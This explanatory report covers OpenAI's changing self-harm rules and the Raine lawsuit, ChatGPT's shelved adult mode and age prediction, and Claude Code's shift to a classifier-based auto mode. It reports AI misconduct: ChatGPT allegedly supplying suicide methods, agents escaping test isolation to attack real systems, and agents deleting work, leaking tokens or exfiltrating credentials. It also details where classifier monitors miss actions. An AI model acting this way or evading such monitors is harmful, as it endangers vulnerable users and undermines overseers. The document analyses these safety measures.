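OpenAI's early guidelines called for ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024 the company added an instruction to stay in the conversation when a user is in distress, still without giving any help with self-harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents allege that OpenAI deliberately removed a safeguard that could have protected him. The rules did become more permissive, but less so than the parents' lawyers claim, and nobody has shown publicly that the change led to his death.

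xAI's edit to Grok's prompt took effect at once, but OpenAI's rules reach users mainly through training. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes them as guidelines for researchers and for the trainers whose feedback shapes the model. A change on paper may therefore reach users months later, or only in part.

### Three versions of the rules

Fortune (2023) reported that the early guidelines were dated July 2022 and that OpenAI updated them that December, shortly after ChatGPT's launch. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the Raines reproduces the relevant passage. It seems to be meant for the people who wrote training answers, who were to provide "a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" when a user requested inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.

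A request for a suicide method clearly falls under this rule. A user who writes that he wants to die has not asked for such content, and the passage gives no instruction for answering him. The lawyers nevertheless read the rule as a ban on "any discussion of suicide or self-harm". OpenAI's trainers may have applied it that broadly, but the wording does not require that.

On 8 May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The *Model Spec* (2024) separates rules, which users and outside developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. One rule was that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In the accompanying example, a user asks for painless ways to die. The approved answer declines and points the user to help, while the answer marked as wrong lists methods.

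OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to help users in conversations about mental health "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. By default, it "should not change or quit the conversation". OpenAI marked as wrong an answer in which the model says it isn't comfortable with the subject and suggests a different one.

The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 12 February 2025 kept both instructions. It put the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm at the highest level of authority, above the instruction to stay. The ban was as strict as before, although OpenAI moved it under a heading that sounds weaker, "Take extra care in risky situations". A new list of "disallowed content" included sexual content involving minors and instructions for weapons, but not self-harm.

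The move made the rules stricter in one respect. The 2024 version had barred ChatGPT from refusing to translate, summarise or otherwise rework text the user supplied, even if another rule would forbid the result. In 2025 OpenAI limited this exception to certain kinds of disallowed content, so it no longer overrode the ban on enabling self-harm.

| | 2022 guideline | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
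| User asks for a suicide method | Refuse | Refuse and point to help | Refuse and point to help |
| User discloses suicidal thoughts | No instruction in the passage on inappropriate content | Stay, listen and offer crisis resources | Same, in more detail |
| Can a user override the ban on enabling self-harm? | Not stated | No | No |

The main relaxation was therefore in May 2024, and it concerned people who disclose suicidal thoughts rather than people who ask for methods.

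### The case against a flat refusal

A serious clinical argument supports that change. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may not have told anyone else. A reply of "I can't answer that" gives them no phone number and may confirm their fear that nobody wants to hear about it. They may then stop talking about it altogether, or try a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Wang, Howe and colleagues (2026) studied how users and mental health professionals view refusals on sensitive subjects, and they note reports that such refusals have caused "real-world harm".

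This is a good reason to drop the flat refusal, but a weaker reason to let a chatbot continue the conversation for hours. A model can respond kindly and still refer the person to someone better placed to help. The Raines' lawyers cite an open letter of September 2025 in which a group of clinicians recommended roughly this approach. They wrote that at the first sign of suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should tell users that it is not human and cannot provide the support they need. It should then direct them to someone they trust or, in the US, to the 988 crisis line, which takes calls and texts at any hour.

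The family's suit calls for a firmer limit, under which ChatGPT would automatically end conversations when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). This would prevent the worst answers, but it would also cut off some people when they are in the most danger, so what the last message offered them would matter a great deal.

### What the Raine family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 and amended their complaint on 22 October. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) explains that the amendment changed the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. The Raines' lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

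Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods from January 2025, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a farewell note. The lawyers argue that OpenAI made this possible by weakening its rules twice. The company dropped the refusal five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and removed self-harm from the list of disallowed content two months before he died.

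The lawyers allege that OpenAI had a commercial motive. They claim it saw refusals as an interruption that shortened people's use of ChatGPT. They also claim that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to beat a Google event by one day, which compressed months of planned safety testing into a week.

They call the resulting instructions contradictory because ChatGPT had to keep talking about self-harm without encouraging it. As a criticism of the written rules, this is unconvincing. A model can decline to give a method and keep listening, as it does in OpenAI's own example from February 2025, and the ban took priority if it conflicted with the instruction to keep talking. But a model learns from examples and feedback and does not look up the rules before each answer, so a habit of warm, accommodating replies could gradually override a rarely used refusal.

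The family's lawyers go further in a summary, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), claiming that OpenAI "downgraded" the ban in February 2025 to an instruction to take care. That is wrong because the published text still contains the ban, as Ostrovsky points out. The complaint itself concedes this but alleges that OpenAI knew the ban was ineffective.

According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's moderation system, a safety classifier, flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The system seriously missed the risk in a photograph Adam sent on his last night, scoring it at 0% for self-harm.

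If these counts are right, the classifier detected the danger many times, but OpenAI never used it to stop a conversation. Uber similarly recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

Some of the lawyers' other numbers are harder to interpret. According to their summary, Adam had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, of which 1.6% contained self-harm language. In April he had 300 a day, of which 17%, or about 50 a day, contained it, but the classifier flagged little more than 20 messages a week. The lawyers do not explain how they counted. Either they included a much wider range of language or the classifier missed most of it.

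### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

In *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen’s Death*, Harrison Dupré describes asking OpenAI why it had changed the guidance and whether it had consulted mental health experts. The company's statement expressed sympathy and listed its current safeguards, but answered neither question.

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT.

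The two sides' figures are compatible. According to Harrison Dupré, the family says ChatGPT pointed Adam to the crisis line in only 20% of the exchanges in which it mentioned suicide. With 1,275 mentions, that would be roughly 250 referrals and 1,000 mentions without one. ChatGPT could have recommended help often and still given dangerous answers in between.

The courts have not settled who is right. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that a court had coordinated some mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding. By 1 December 2026 the proceeding covered 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, says the families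 are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated suits against the company in October, with claims that often resemble those Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media.

### Evidence that the rule change caused the death

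The biggest gap is that nobody outside OpenAI knows which rules shaped the model Adam used. When OpenAI published the Model Spec in May 2024, it wrote that it had "not yet used" the document in its current form, although parts came from material it had already used in training. GPT-4o launched five days later. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models did "not yet fully reflect" the newer version. The instruction to stay may have reached ChatGPT before May 2024, well after it, or only in part, and OpenAI's training records could show when.

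The worst of the alleged answers also broke the rules in force at the time. In 2022, 2024 and 2025, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide methods, so the immediate failure was that the model did not follow its instructions. It might have failed to follow a stricter rule too.

The relaxation could still have contributed indirectly, by producing longer conversations in which the model became less likely to refuse. Some evidence supports this. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" during long exchanges, the Daily Journal reported. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

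OpenAI's test results support this. The family's lawyers cite its safety report on GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor. GPT-4o had scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but it scored 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The conversations may also have been harder in other ways, so length might not explain the whole drop. But the result suggests that OpenAI's original tests were a poor check on a model it had told to keep talking.

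OpenAI could test the link more directly by training two copies of a model, one with the instruction to stay and one without, and running both through the same long conversations. It has not published such a comparison. xAI did something similar with Grok when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time, though that is far cheaper than retraining.

The timing proves little. The lawyers stress that Adam's use soared after February 2025, but they also say that the flags had been rising since December and that ChatGPT was discussing methods in January. A deepening crisis could have increased his use under any rules. GPT-4o also drew on details from earlier chats, and OpenAI has admitted that the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous". Either trait could have mattered more than the written rule.

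Data on many users would be more informative than one person's history. The lawyers allege "on information and belief", meaning that they believe the claim but lack first-hand knowledge, that OpenAI's internal reports showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024. Those reports, if they exist, may come out during the court process. Even then, nobody can know what Adam would have done after a refusal. The family may not need to prove this link to win, since they also accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn.

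### New controls in August and September 2025

OpenAI responded by adding controls and did not bring back the flat refusal. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, set out plans for the next 120 days. The company would introduce parental controls within a month and send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

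By late September OpenAI was testing the new routing. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was responding to strong reactions from users. Turley explained that the system could switch models for a single message when a conversation turned emotional, and then switch back. This routing resembles the fallback that Anthropic uses for biology questions, except that OpenAI sends the user to a more careful model rather than a less capable one. A false positive changes the tone of the user's conversation partway through.

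Edelson PC dismisses the new measures as cosmetic. Parents have to find the controls and switch them on, and a Washington Post reporter got around them within minutes. The lawyers mainly object that OpenAI left the instruction to keep talking in place. On 3 October OpenAI also updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, to recognise distress more reliably.

### Altman's statement of 14 October 2025

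Eleven days after that update, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would loosen its limits again. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* quotes his post. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said the company had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He promised a version with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o, and erotica for verified adults in December.

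Altman did not list the restrictions he had in mind or give any figures. OpenAI published figures on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported four months later, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

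OpenAI also compared its models and published further scores in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The table gives the results for suicide and self-harm.

| Measure | Earlier model | Updated GPT-5 | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fully met OpenAI's standard in over 1,000 hard conversations | 77% (GPT-5, August) | 91% | AI |
| Answers free of disallowed content, self-harm intent | 87.4% (GPT-5, August) | 93.3% | AI |
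| Answers free of disallowed content, self-harm instructions | 80.5% (GPT-5, August) | 89.0% | AI |
| Undesired answers in hard conversations, 630 answers reviewed | GPT-4o | 52% fewer | Clinicians |
| Answers in real use that fell short of OpenAI's standard | GPT-5, August | 65% fewer (estimate) | Not stated |

The update probably improved ChatGPT's answers. Clinicians and AI graders both found fewer bad ones, although each group compared the new model with a different predecessor. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in a new set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty, which addresses the weakness it had admitted in August.

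There are reasons to discount the scores somewhat. OpenAI wrote the definitions of a good answer, then used them both to train the model and to grade it. The clinicians were more independent, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. The gain was also smallest on requests for self-harm instructions, the test closest to the allegations in the Raine case. Failures on that test fell by 44%, but about one answer in nine still failed. OpenAI chose these cases to be hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

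OpenAI did not publish the remaining rate of bad answers, which would be needed to support Altman's statement. A 65% reduction could leave very different levels of risk. If 1% of the 1.35 million people received a bad answer in a given week, that would be 13,500 people, and if 0.1% did, it would be 1,350.

Another problem is that the tests measured ChatGPT after OpenAI had tightened it, whereas Altman was proposing to loosen it and make it more like GPT-4o, which had done worse in the clinicians' comparison. The October figures therefore support Altman's claim of progress, but OpenAI would have had to run the same tests on the relaxed version to support his conclusion that relaxing the restrictions was safe.

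His claim about the downsides of the restrictions was better supported, though OpenAI published no measure of those either. Suicidal conversations are rare, so false positives outnumber real cases here too. If a classifier caught 90% of the 0.15% of users at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, nearly nine in ten of the people it flagged would not be at risk. OpenAI makes the same point about rare conditions and accepts some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

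Altman's phrase "in most cases" suggests relaxing the limits for most people and keeping them for those at risk. Safety would then depend on telling the two groups apart, and OpenAI described detecting suicidal conversations as "an ongoing area of research".

### Changes in 2026

OpenAI's later work has focused on that problem. In February 2026 it announced that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. Parents who used parental controls already received safety notifications about their teenagers. The company was also developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

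In May, OpenAI made a larger change, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A specially trained model now writes safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations, so a question that looks harmless on its own may get a more cautious answer if the user described a suicide plan the week before. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The Raines' lawyers had alleged that GPT-4o ignored this kind of accumulated evidence.

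OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations. It also reports a 39% improvement across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

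This time OpenAI also checked the effect on other users. In its internal tests of everyday chats, people showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with a user in later conversations. Even so, the approach seems more promising than refusing outright or loosening the rules for everyone, because most people would notice no difference and the extra caution would mainly affect those who had shown signs of danger.

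## ChatGPT's planned adult mode: a relaxation that depended on an age check

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. It postponed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The plan depended on telling adults from children, and OpenAI's age-prediction system had reportedly mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. But some of the strongest objections had nothing to do with age.

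### The plan and its delays

OpenAI had been considering the idea since at least May 2024, when it published the first Model Spec. Joanne Jang, who helped write it, told NPR that the company wanted to discuss whether its products should always ban erotic text and nude images (Michigan Public, 2024). In February 2025, OpenAI loosened the rules to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, according to *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025).

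Two months later, TechCrunch (2025) tested ChatGPT with accounts set up for minors. The chatbot sometimes wrote explicit sexual descriptions, and in one case wrote hundreds of words of erotica before mentioning that users had to be over 18.

Altman posted on 14 October 2025 that adult mode would launch in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says he had not warned his staff. In December Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026. Briefly's *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in Q1 2026* says the company first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages.

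The planned adult mode would have covered text but not explicit images, audio or video. Gizbot's *ChatGPT Adult Mode Reportedly Launching in First Quarter of 2026* says it would have been off until a user asked for it.

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again to work on what a spokesperson called "a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan. The company confirmed to the newspaper that the feature was "on hold" with no timeline, according to Business Today (2026). In September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that adult mode still had no launch date and that the limits on erotica remained.

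### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

A ban on erotica for all users doesn't depend on knowing their ages. Lifting it only for adults would have made the age check the main barrier between children and the content, so OpenAI could lift the ban safely only if the check worked.

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals: how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. The help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. For example, someone who asks about algebra homework every weekday afternoon is probably a teenager, but could be a tutor.

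When the age check is inconclusive, ChatGPT applies the under-18 protections, which reduce sexual and romantic role play and other sensitive content. An adult placed under them by mistake can restore full access by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

This corrects only the error of treating an adult as a child, because a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has no reason to complain. The cautious default doesn't help that 15-year-old either if the system wrongly classifies them as an adult with high confidence.

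OpenAI could make the age check stricter, but it would then wrongly flag more adults as minors. If the reported number of minors is right, roughly 800 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in early 2026 were adults. If a stricter check wrongly flagged 5% of them (an invented figure), 40 million adults would have to prove their age or accept the teenage version of ChatGPT.

### The estimate of 12 million accounts

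The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the age-check system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. The newspaper put the number of under-18s who used ChatGPT each week at around 100 million. At that error rate, the system would class about 12 million of them as adults.

The figure of 12 million is an upper bound on how many minors this one error could have exposed to erotica in a given week. It assumes that the 12% error rate applied to all 100 million minors at launch, that ChatGPT offered adult mode to every account it classed as adult, and that every minor with access used it. The last assumption is clearly too pessimistic, since users would have had to switch the mode on. If one in ten of the misclassified minors had done so, 1.2 million would have seen erotica. The error rate may also have fallen after the Journal's sources saw it.

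A separate, compulsory identity check would have changed the estimate much more, because exposure would then have depended mostly on how many minors got through the check. Reports conflict on whether OpenAI planned one. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says the company relied on age prediction "rather than hard identity checks". Business Today says users would probably have had to verify that they were over 18, which fits Altman's promise of erotica for "verified adults".

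Age prediction might not have caught a teenager who persuaded an older sibling to take the selfie for Persona's age check. According to OpenAI's help page, the company stops running age prediction on an account once Persona has verified the user.

The calculation leaves out some exposure. Teenagers could use a parent's account, and more minors use ChatGPT over a year than in any one week. The minors who switched the mode on might also have been harder to identify than the average minor, because 17-year-olds behave more like adults than 13-year-olds do and are probably more interested in erotica.

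### Where the figures come from

Both numbers come from the Journal, and OpenAI has not confirmed either. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Even if that is true, unlocking erotica may require a stricter standard than hiding gory content from teenagers.

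The Financial Times separately reported an error rate above 10%, but it may have been describing a different measure, so its report doesn't necessarily confirm the earlier figure. The Next Web took it to mean that the system could misclassify roughly one in ten of all users. With 100 million minors among 900 million users, a system that classed everyone as an adult would be wrong about only 11% of users, yet it would miss every minor. An overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the system protects minors. The relevant figure is the share of minors it classes as adults, which OpenAI has not published.

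### Objections that a better age check would not have met

On the day of Altman's post, OpenAI also introduced a council of eight outside experts on mental health and technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advisory and says the company remains responsible for its decisions. When OpenAI briefed them on adult mode in January 2026, they unanimously objected, according to the Journal. They warned that minors would find ways to access it and that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

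The warning about dependence applies to adults as much as to teenagers. So do several concerns that The Decoder attributes to OpenAI staff, such as compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the loss of real relationships. These were expert judgements rather than measurements, and nobody published an estimate of how many users would be affected. OpenAI evidently considered the question open, since according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product.

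Another obstacle was that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. The Financial Times reported that engineers struggled to reverse this training. When they trained the models on material that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

A blanket refusal has the advantage of blocking illegal sexual content without having to recognise it as illegal. Under a rule that allows some erotica, the model or a filter has to distinguish permitted from prohibited content within each story, including long ones that change direction halfway through. OpenAI would have replaced one fairly simple control with two difficult ones, since it also had to determine the user's age.

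Investors worried more about reputation. Some asked why OpenAI would take the risk for a product with "relatively small upside", The Next Web reports. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) adds that Grok's sexual images, including images of children, had alarmed investors. The businessman Mark Cuban had made a similar prediction in October, arguing that parents would not trust the age check and would steer their children to other chatbots (Fortune, 2025).

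### The case for adult mode

The ban is meant to protect minors, but it also keeps adults, who are a large majority of users, from getting material that is legal in many countries and sold in ordinary bookshops. If the Journal's figure is right, about one in nine weekly users is a minor.

A month before he announced the plan, Altman (2025) argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that adults should be able to use ChatGPT as they want within very broad limits, for example to flirt or to get help with a story that depicts a suicide. After the backlash to the announcement, he compared the plan to R-rated films and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025).

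Refusing to write erotica doesn't remove the demand for it, either. Axios cites a finding by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute that about one in five American adults have used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner. A futurist interviewed by Axios expects smaller companies to take over the market, and some may check ages less carefully than OpenAI would. This is a reasonable argument for relaxing the restriction, although adults who can easily get erotica elsewhere lose less when ChatGPT refuses.

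Adult mode would benefit adults but place much of the risk on minors. Altman puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, so by his own principles the age check had to work before adult mode launched.

A compulsory identity check for adult mode would probably have been the most defensible version of the plan. It would have applied only to people who wanted the feature, and it would have relied much less on guessing users' ages from their behaviour. Adults would have had to show their face or passport to use a sexual feature, which many would dislike, even though Persona deletes the images within seven days and OpenAI never receives them. Altman has called asking for ID a worthwhile privacy compromise. The check would not have resolved the council's concern about dependence.

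### Why OpenAI stopped when it did

OpenAI's stated reason was the need for research, but the decision also made commercial sense. The company closed its video app Sora in the same week and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania's law school told Axios, in *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), that he would see the decision first as "simply a pure business decision".

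The order of events somewhat supports his reading. OpenAI had heard the council's objections in January and told its members that it would go ahead anyway. The safety evidence may have been necessary for the reversal, but it had not been sufficient two months earlier. OpenAI also never published an error rate that age prediction had to reach before launch, so outsiders can't tell whether a missed date meant a failed test, or how much the test results counted.

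Stopping before launch was still much less harmful than stopping afterwards. xAI learned what Grok's instructions could do only after the public had seen the resulting posts. OpenAI found the errors in its age check while the limits on erotica still applied to everyone, so a teenager misclassified as an adult got the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

Withdrawing a feature can also hurt people who rely on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in 2025, users protested that they had lost friendships and romances with the chatbot. Nolan reports that almost 6,000 people signed one petition, and OpenAI brought the model back. OpenAI would probably have found an erotic companion even harder to withdraw.

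### Age prediction since the shelving

OpenAI kept the age-prediction system but now uses it to place minors in a stricter version of ChatGPT. This version, ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026 and applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 and to those the system predicts are under 18. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI's rules for this version forbid romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. If the system fails to identify a minor, that user gets the version for adults, which still limits erotica, so the error does less harm than it would have under adult mode.

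Even when an age check correctly identifies teenagers, the stricter rules applied to them must also work. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October and rated it "unsafe". Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programmes, said it behaved much like the previous version in alerting parents to trouble, acting like a friend and doing homework for its users. His complaints did not concern erotica, but adult mode would also have relied on stricter rules for teenagers.

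## Claude Code: from human approval of each action to an automatic check

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. At first it asked permission before nearly every action. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a safety classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user, and in August it began making auto mode the default. Anthropic's tests suggest that the classifier stops far more dangerous commands than people who have got used to clicking "approve", but it is much less certain that it does better than a careful reviewer.

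### Why the prompts wore out

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's original design. The agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing one or running a command, apart from a few harmless commands such as displaying a file. Users could therefore stop a mistake before it happened. But a long task could produce dozens of prompts, nearly all for routine steps, and the user couldn't leave the agent to work alone. Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

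Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual prompts. That difference is stronger evidence of inattention, although people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

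Many users had also disabled prompts on their own. As of June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as approving anything run through Python. It isn't clear whether these percentages refer to all users or only to those with a rule, but even in the second case, nearly a quarter of users had a rule that covered almost anything. Also, 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

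Some of these users still supervised the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for new users. Many had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

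### Sandboxing as the first alternative

In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a sandbox for the commands Claude Code runs. By default, a command in the sandbox can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any program the command starts. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, users need both because a hijacked agent could send private files to an attacker if there were no network limit, and could tamper with the computer to regain network access if there were no file limit.

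Commands that stay within these limits can run without a prompt. *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement, says prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal testing. At that rate, someone who used to see 100 prompts a day would see 16, which may be few enough to read.

The sandbox takes some upkeep, however. Linux users have to install extra software, and some common tools, such as Docker, don't work inside it. Tools also need permission to use additional folders or internet addresses. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Even when the sandbox is running, its default limits let commands read most files on the computer, and approving a large site such as GitHub may let them send private data out.

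Isolation can also fail outright. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins by Claude models. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. These agents were working on hacking tasks, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would escape. But both companies have far more security expertise than most Claude Code users, so those users can't assume that a sandbox will contain an agent just because they have turned it on.

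Sandboxes are still useful because people and classifiers can both misjudge a request. InfoQ (2026) describes an Anthropic exercise in which a deceived employee asked Claude Code to send login credentials outside the company. Claude Code complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The request appeared to be authorised, so limiting what the agent could reach would have been a better defence than judging again what the user wanted.

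### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented it as a safer alternative to bypassing the prompts, but still recommended using it in an isolated environment. The company had reason to worry about unsupervised agents because its internal incident log included cases where agents had deleted shared work after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token and tried to alter a live database.

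In the launch version, each action went through up to five steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, went ahead. So did actions that a narrow user-written rule allowed. Auto mode suspended broad rules, such as approval for anything run through Python.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also went ahead, because users can review them with version control, software that keeps a history of changes.
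3. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, went to the classifier. Its first stage gave only a yes or no, and Anthropic had instructed it to lean towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flagged the action, a second stage reasoned through the same information before making the final decision.
5. If the second stage blocked the action, Claude received the reason and looked for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stopped and asked the user.

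The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It left out the results because they can contain prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page. A separate check scans the results and warns Claude about anything suspicious.

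Without the results, if Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the name or invented it. But when Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions. A version that read only the actions had the fewest misses but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

At launch the classifier had more than 20 default rules on what to block. They covered destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping review on shared systems. A user's request could override a rule, but only if it clearly covered the action. For example, "clean up my branches" did not authorise Claude to delete a batch of branches (separate lines of work on the same code). Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve,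 including sending code or secrets outside.

Anthropic has also loosened the rule for unattended runs that reach either limit on blocked actions. At launch, Claude Code ended these runs because nobody was there to ask. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, they now continue, although the blocked action still doesn't happen. False positives are therefore less likely to cut a run short, but an agent that keeps trying to do something dangerous gets more chances to find a version the classifier will miss.

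### What the launch tests found

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions that Claude Code took inside the company, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
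| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can clear a flagged action but can't catch one that the first stage let through, so adding it could only reduce false positives and increase misses. False positives fell by 95%, from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions. Misses became about two and a half times as common on the overreaching actions and about three times as common on the data leaks.

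This was probably a good trade for a tool meant to run unattended. With the first stage alone, about one in 12 harmless actions would have set off a false alarm, and many users would have gone back to bypassing the checks. With both stages, the rate is about one in 250, and Claude can often find another way to do the task.

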